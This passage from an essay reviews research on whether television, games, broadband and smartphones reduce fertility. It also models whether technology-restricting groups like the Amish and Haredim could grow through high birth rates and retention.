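Human populations offer a more direct test of selection than language models do, because people already use technologies that satisfy their drives and demographers record birth rates. Contraception, games, pornography and phones may satisfy evolved drives without producing children, which is how Miller explains the silence of aliens. These technologies are much milder than wireheading, since a game, for example, still works through the eyes and ears.

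The hypothesis has two steps. First, pleasurable technologies reduce births. Second, groups that resist these technologies have more children, pass on their resistance and grow as a share of the population. The first could be true and the second false, for instance if the children of people who resist phones all buy phones.

### Games and working hours

In a 2021 paper, Mark Aguiar and colleagues asked whether better video games had led young American men to work less. Since 2000, men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours by more than older men, and they spent much of the extra time on computers. But someone who loses a job may play games simply because he has more free time. Aguiar and colleagues therefore estimated how young men usually divide extra free time, and treated any rise in gaming beyond that as a sign that games had improved.

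A 2017 version of the paper calculated that better games and other computer leisure reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3%. This would explain 38% to 79% of the difference between the decline in their hours and the decline in older men's. The method is indirect because it doesn't use an experiment in which only some men were given better games. The effect is also small, since 3% of a 40-hour week is a little over an hour.

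### Television and broadband

Television seems to lower fertility, but not always because people enjoy it. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas of Brazil that Globo, the country's main producer of soap operas, reached at different times. Women in areas with Globo had fewer children and were roughly 5 or 6% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner. Evidence from children's names and the plots of the soap operas suggests that the stories had an effect beyond that of simply having a television.

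*Television and fertility* (Bönisch and Hyll, 2022) found something similar in East Germany, where hills blocked West German television in some areas. Western programmes promoted families with one child or none, and fertility was lower where people could watch them. In both countries, television may have changed how many children people wanted. Fertility might not fall in a group that watched only programmes about large, happy families.

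Weaker evidence suggests that television also competes with sex. Lucas and Wilson, in *Does Television Kill Your Sex Life?*, used surveys of nearly 4 million people in 80 countries and found that people with a television were about 6% less likely to have had sex in the past week. This is only a correlation, though wealth doesn't seem to explain it. Fetzer, Pardo and Shanghavi, in *An Urban Legend?!*, studied what happened when Colombia rationed electricity for most of 1992. Rationing raised the probability of having a baby by 4%, and the effect was permanent, so women weren't just having the same children earlier. But power cuts also remove light and evening work, so the effect may not be due to the loss of television alone.

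Broadband brings entertainment into the home, but it can also make it easier to combine children with a job. In *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?*, Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019) compared German households at different distances from the local telephone exchange, because fast connections were much more expensive to provide beyond about 4.2 kilometres. Access raised births among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, apparently by letting them work from home or part-time. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because the estimated increase of 13.3 percentage points a year is implausibly large when only about 7% of women aged 25 to 45 had a baby in a given year.

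### The iPhone as a natural experiment

The most striking recent evidence concerns smartphones. From June 2007 until February 2011, AT&T was the only US carrier for the iPhone, and its network didn't reach everywhere. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%.

Teenage births fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and 13.8% in the uncovered ones. But 66% of people in the average covered county lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the average uncovered one, so the difference could be due to urban living. To adjust for this, Myers and Hooper gave more weight to uncovered counties with similar populations in one analysis, and to those where births had followed a similar path before 2008 in another. They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0%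 among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with mostly smaller effects at older ages. If these estimates are right, the iPhone explains 33 to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate between 2007 and 2011.

Their best evidence comes from other phone companies. Coverage by Verizon or Sprint, which had fast networks but no iPhone, made no difference to births among young women in 2008 and 2009. After both companies began selling Android smartphones in late 2009, teenage births started to fall in the areas they covered too.

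In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd doubts that the comparison is fair. AT&T built its network in richer, more populous areas, and the Great Recession began just as the iPhone spread. If the housing crash reduced births more in cities, the adjustments might not remove the difference. The first method effectively relies on only 77 uncovered counties, and the second matches trends over a few years. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts home repossessions, which an iPhone couldn't have caused.

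The early iPhone was also expensive and limited. It had no App Store until July 2008, and Instagram did not launch until October 2010. In May 2011, about 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Myers and Hooper calculate that couples in which at least one partner had one would need to have 14 to 37% fewer births to produce their results for this age group. That is possible if phones also change the social lives of people who don't own them, but it would be a large effect for a phone that did not yet have Snapchat or Tinder.

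### How phones might reduce births

ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) suggests that phones fill the spare time in which people used to meet partners, but acknowledges that its data can't show this. Between 2003 and 2024, the time Americans aged 15 to 19 spent with friends fell from 141 minutes a day to 43.

Some of Myers and Hooper's results don't fit this explanation well. The estimated effect was almost the same for married women as for unmarried women, and for later births as for first births, even though a married woman with a child has already met a partner. The effect was also absent among Black women, which nobody has explained.

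Teenagers didn't clearly have less sex either. In a national survey, the share of girls and women aged 15 to 19 who had sex in the past month was 24% in 2002 and 25% in 2017–2019. But the share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. For this age group, better contraception may have reduced births more than spending less time with friends did. Sex did become less common among women in their twenties and early thirties, so the explanation may differ by age.

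*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) argues that phones changed teenagers' behaviour all at once because teenagers want to be where their friends are. In a simplified version of the paper's model, meeting in person is worth 6 points if everyone else does it and 0 if nobody does. A phone is worth 8 points, plus up to 6 more as friends join, minus its price. At a price of 5, a teenager whose friends all meet in person gets 6 points from joining them and 3 from the phone, so nobody switches. If the price falls below 2, everybody does. If it then rises back to 5, they all stay on their phones, because the phone now gives them 9 points and meeting in person gives them 0.

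This matters for the second step of the hypothesis because a family that bans phones on its own may isolate its children, while children in a community that bans them can still meet one another.

To test the effect on births, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the fact that hills and mountains make phone masts more expensive. They estimate that teenage births fell by about 9.8 percentage points more between 2003 and 2018 in counties with 10 percentage points more 4G coverage. This estimate is probably too large. For a county that went from no coverage to 90%, it implies a fall of about 59%, or roughly the whole national decline over the period, although teenage births had been falling since 1991. Rugged counties also tend to be poorer, and adjusting for income shrinks the estimate by about 65%. The researchers leave income out because they think phone coverage itself affects it, but mountainous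 terrain was making people poorer long before phones existed.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also found that teenage births fell faster after about 2007 in a typical country among the 128 they examined, while births to women over 25 showed no separate change. Myers and Hooper do find effects on older women, but the two results may be compatible. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo first subtract changes in each country's overall birth rate, so anything that lowered births equally at every age would not show up in their results.

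In a later paper, *Wide and Shallow* (2026), the same two economists propose that digital technology encourages people to have many shallow relationships instead of a few deep ones. That could affect marriages as well as dating, which might explain why the iPhone results look similar for married women.

If phones do lower births, pleasure may not be the reason. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that better 4G coverage also increased teenage suicides, though this estimate uses the same method and has the same weaknesses. When people can't put down a device that makes some of them miserable, their experience is closer to "wanting" than to bliss.

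In Nigeria, mobile internet seems to have reduced early births. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Gao, Mullally and colleagues, 2025) compared areas that got 3G at different times. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage cut the yearly chance of a birth by 11.4 to 15.7% among those aged 12 to 20. It had no clear effect at 20 to 25 and slightly increased births among older women. Contraceptive use didn't change in the youngest group, but they moved in with partners later and were more likely to have paid work. They seem to have had fewer children because they became more productive in the ordinary sense, which is nearly the reverse of the wirehead story.

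### Housing, education and later marriage

An opinion piece in Reason (2026) points out that birth rates were falling long before smartphones, and attributes the focus on phones to moral panic. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo accept that the decline came first and argue only that phones sped it up. Other causes must have started the decline, but they don't necessarily explain why it became steeper.

Myers and Hooper argue that the cause of the American decline in births must be large, have changed around 2007, and have affected nearly every social group. Expensive housing is a poor explanation for the 70% fall in teenage births since 2007, because many teenage births are unplanned, though it might persuade a couple aged 32 to wait. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could smartphones be to blame for falling birth rates?* (2026), which summarises an analysis in the *Financial Times*, adds that births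 are falling in rich and poor countries and among people with more and less education. This makes a purely national cause unlikely, but girls' schooling and ideas about family life have spread around the world, as smartphones have.

European evidence on how education affects fertility is mixed, according to *The Effect of Education on Fertility* (2023), which studies a reform that added a ninth year of compulsory schooling in West Germany. More schooling can raise the income a mother gives up to look after a child, but it can also change whom she marries.

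Later marriage and parenthood are partly a rival explanation and partly a way phones could lower birth rates. The average age at first birth in the United States rose from 25.9 in 2007 to 28.9 in 2023. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that postponement accounts for about half of the fall in fertility over those years, so some of the missing births may still happen later. But women born in 1990 had averaged 1.62 children by age 33, and at recent birth rates they would end up with about 2.0, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975.

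Smartphones probably reduced births among young women, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The lower estimates of the iPhone's effect, around 3 to 5%, seem more believable to anyone who takes Dowd's objections seriously, and even those could be too high.

### Whether family size passes from parent to child

The second step requires children to resemble their parents. Morosow and Kolk (2019), in *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility?*, report that people from large families consistently tend to have more children themselves. The extra siblings don't seem to be the cause, because chance differences in the number of siblings have little effect. The resemblance probably comes from values that parents and children share, and genes may contribute.

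Fertility can rise even if daughters only partly resemble their mothers in family size. Suppose that half of women have three children and half have one, for an average of two. Three-quarters of the next generation come from the larger families. If all daughters copy their mothers, the average rises to 2.5. If only half do and the rest choose between the two family sizes at random, it rises to 2.25.

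In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts by treating fertility as partly heritable. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would settle near a long-term level. Collins and Page projected that it would rise over time, making the world's future population larger.

Martin Kolk and colleagues had reached a more cautious conclusion in 2014. In their model, people pick up lifestyles from their parents and from everyone else, and each lifestyle has a typical family size. If no new lifestyles appear, the ones that favour large families gradually spread and fertility recovers. But if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing, fertility can stay low indefinitely.

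Samuel Arenberg and colleagues further objected in 2022 that a high-fertility group doesn't necessarily grow, because some of its children leave. If its women have three children each and 60% of the children stay, only 1.8 members replace every two parents, so the group shrinks. The researchers also note that fertility is falling in many high-fertility groups. But their argument is about whether the total population will grow, and a shrinking group can still increase its share if everyone else is shrinking faster.

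In Morosow and Kolk's study of almost 1.5 million Swedes, the link between the number of siblings and later family size was stronger for firstborn children than for those born later. In a family with six children, five are later-born, so large families, which would need to pass on their habits most reliably, may be worse at it. The differences were small, though, and ordinary Swedish families lack the schools and churches of a strict religious community.

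### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict modern technology, grew from about 178,000 people in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. Amish women have roughly six children on average, and about 85% of children join the church as adults. At those rates, the group would grow 2.55-fold each generation, or about 3.4% a year if a generation lasts 28 years, which is almost exactly how fast it has grown.

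Each local Amish church sets its own rules. Most forbid televisions, home computers and electricity from the public grid. Many allow a telephone in a shared hut outside the house, and some allow mobile phones for business.

The Haredim are strictly observant Jews, most of whom live in Israel or the United States. About 1.4 million live in Israel, where they are 14% of the population, and Haredi women there have about 6.4 children each. Estimates of the share who leave the community depend on who counts as Haredi, but most are between 10 and 20%. Rabbinical committees approve "kosher" phones that make calls but block the internet, and some schools turn away children whose homes have unfiltered access. Even so, about two-thirds of Haredi adults in Israel use the internet.

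Both groups are growing quickly, but mostly for reasons other than their device rules. If smartphones reduced births by 5% and all the children of people who avoid them also avoided them, the ratio of users to avoiders would halve in about 13 or 14 generations, or nearly 400 years. By contrast, a group averaging six children per woman quadruples in one generation relative to a population averaging 1.5. The Amish had large families before television existed, and both groups encourage early marriage and discourage contraception. Contraception may be the pleasurable technology that affects birth rates most. Secular Jewish women in Israel have smartphones and still average about two children.

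Device rules may do more by keeping children in the group. In Holmes County, Ohio, the strict Andy Weaver Amish keep about 97% of their children, while the more permissive New Order Amish keep about 60%. With equal family sizes, the stricter church would grow by a factor of 1.6 relative to the other each generation. But strict churches also shun people who leave, so phones and televisions can't explain all of the difference.

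### When a small group becomes the majority

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and its women have 6 children each, while other women have 1.5. The group triples each generation, because every two parents have six children. The rest of the population shrinks to three-quarters of its size, so the ratio of the group to the rest quadruples. If 30% of the group's children leave and then have as many children as everyone else, the group grows only 2.1-fold per generation, and the leavers slow the decline of the rest.

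| Generation | Group's share if nobody leaves | Group's share if 30% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 39% | 16% |
| 4 | 72% | 31% |
| 5 | 91% | 45% |
| 6 | 98% | 53% |

If nobody leaves, the group becomes the majority in the fourth generation, or after about 110 years with generations of 28 years. If 30% leave, it becomes the majority in the sixth, after about 170 years. The group's share eventually approaches 100% with no exit, but never exceeds 60% with 30% leaving, because its leavers keep joining the rest of the population. If more than 37.5% leave, the group never becomes the majority.

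Falling fertility inside the group could matter even more. If nobody leaves but the group's fertility drops by one child each generation, from 6 to 2, and then to 1.5 like everyone else's, its share stops growing at about 49%. If 10% also leave each generation, its share peaks at about a third and then falls. This kind of decline is realistic, since Haredi women in Israel had about 7.5 children each in the early 2000s and have roughly one fewer now.

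Israel's 2003 cut in payments to large families may have contributed to that drop. Only a little over half of Haredi men have jobs, partly because many study religious texts full-time, so the community relies on women's earnings and on support from other taxpayers. Israel's statistics bureau projected in 2017 that the Haredim would make up about 32% of the population by 2065. Well before such a group became the majority, it would probably have to work more or accept less support, and either could change how many children its members have. The Amish support themselves, but each new household needs affordable land or local jobs, and moving closer to outsiders might tempt more of their children to leave.

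Technology also changes much faster than generations turn over. Six generations ago, nobody had a telephone. The iPhone's supposed effect on births appeared within about a year, and a new device could change people's behaviour again before a child born today is old enough to marry. In Kolk's model, each new lifestyle can lower fertility before resistance to the last one has spread.

A community can change its rules faster than natural selection can change its genes. Rabbis can ban a new kind of phone within months, and the community can apply the ban to every child at once. But the ban works only if it covers the right device and parents can see whether their children are using it. Inherited resistance to smartphones would take much longer to spread. If phone users had 5% fewer children and everything else stayed the same, their numbers relative to non-users would fall by only about a quarter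 in six generations, and something else will probably have replaced the phone by then.
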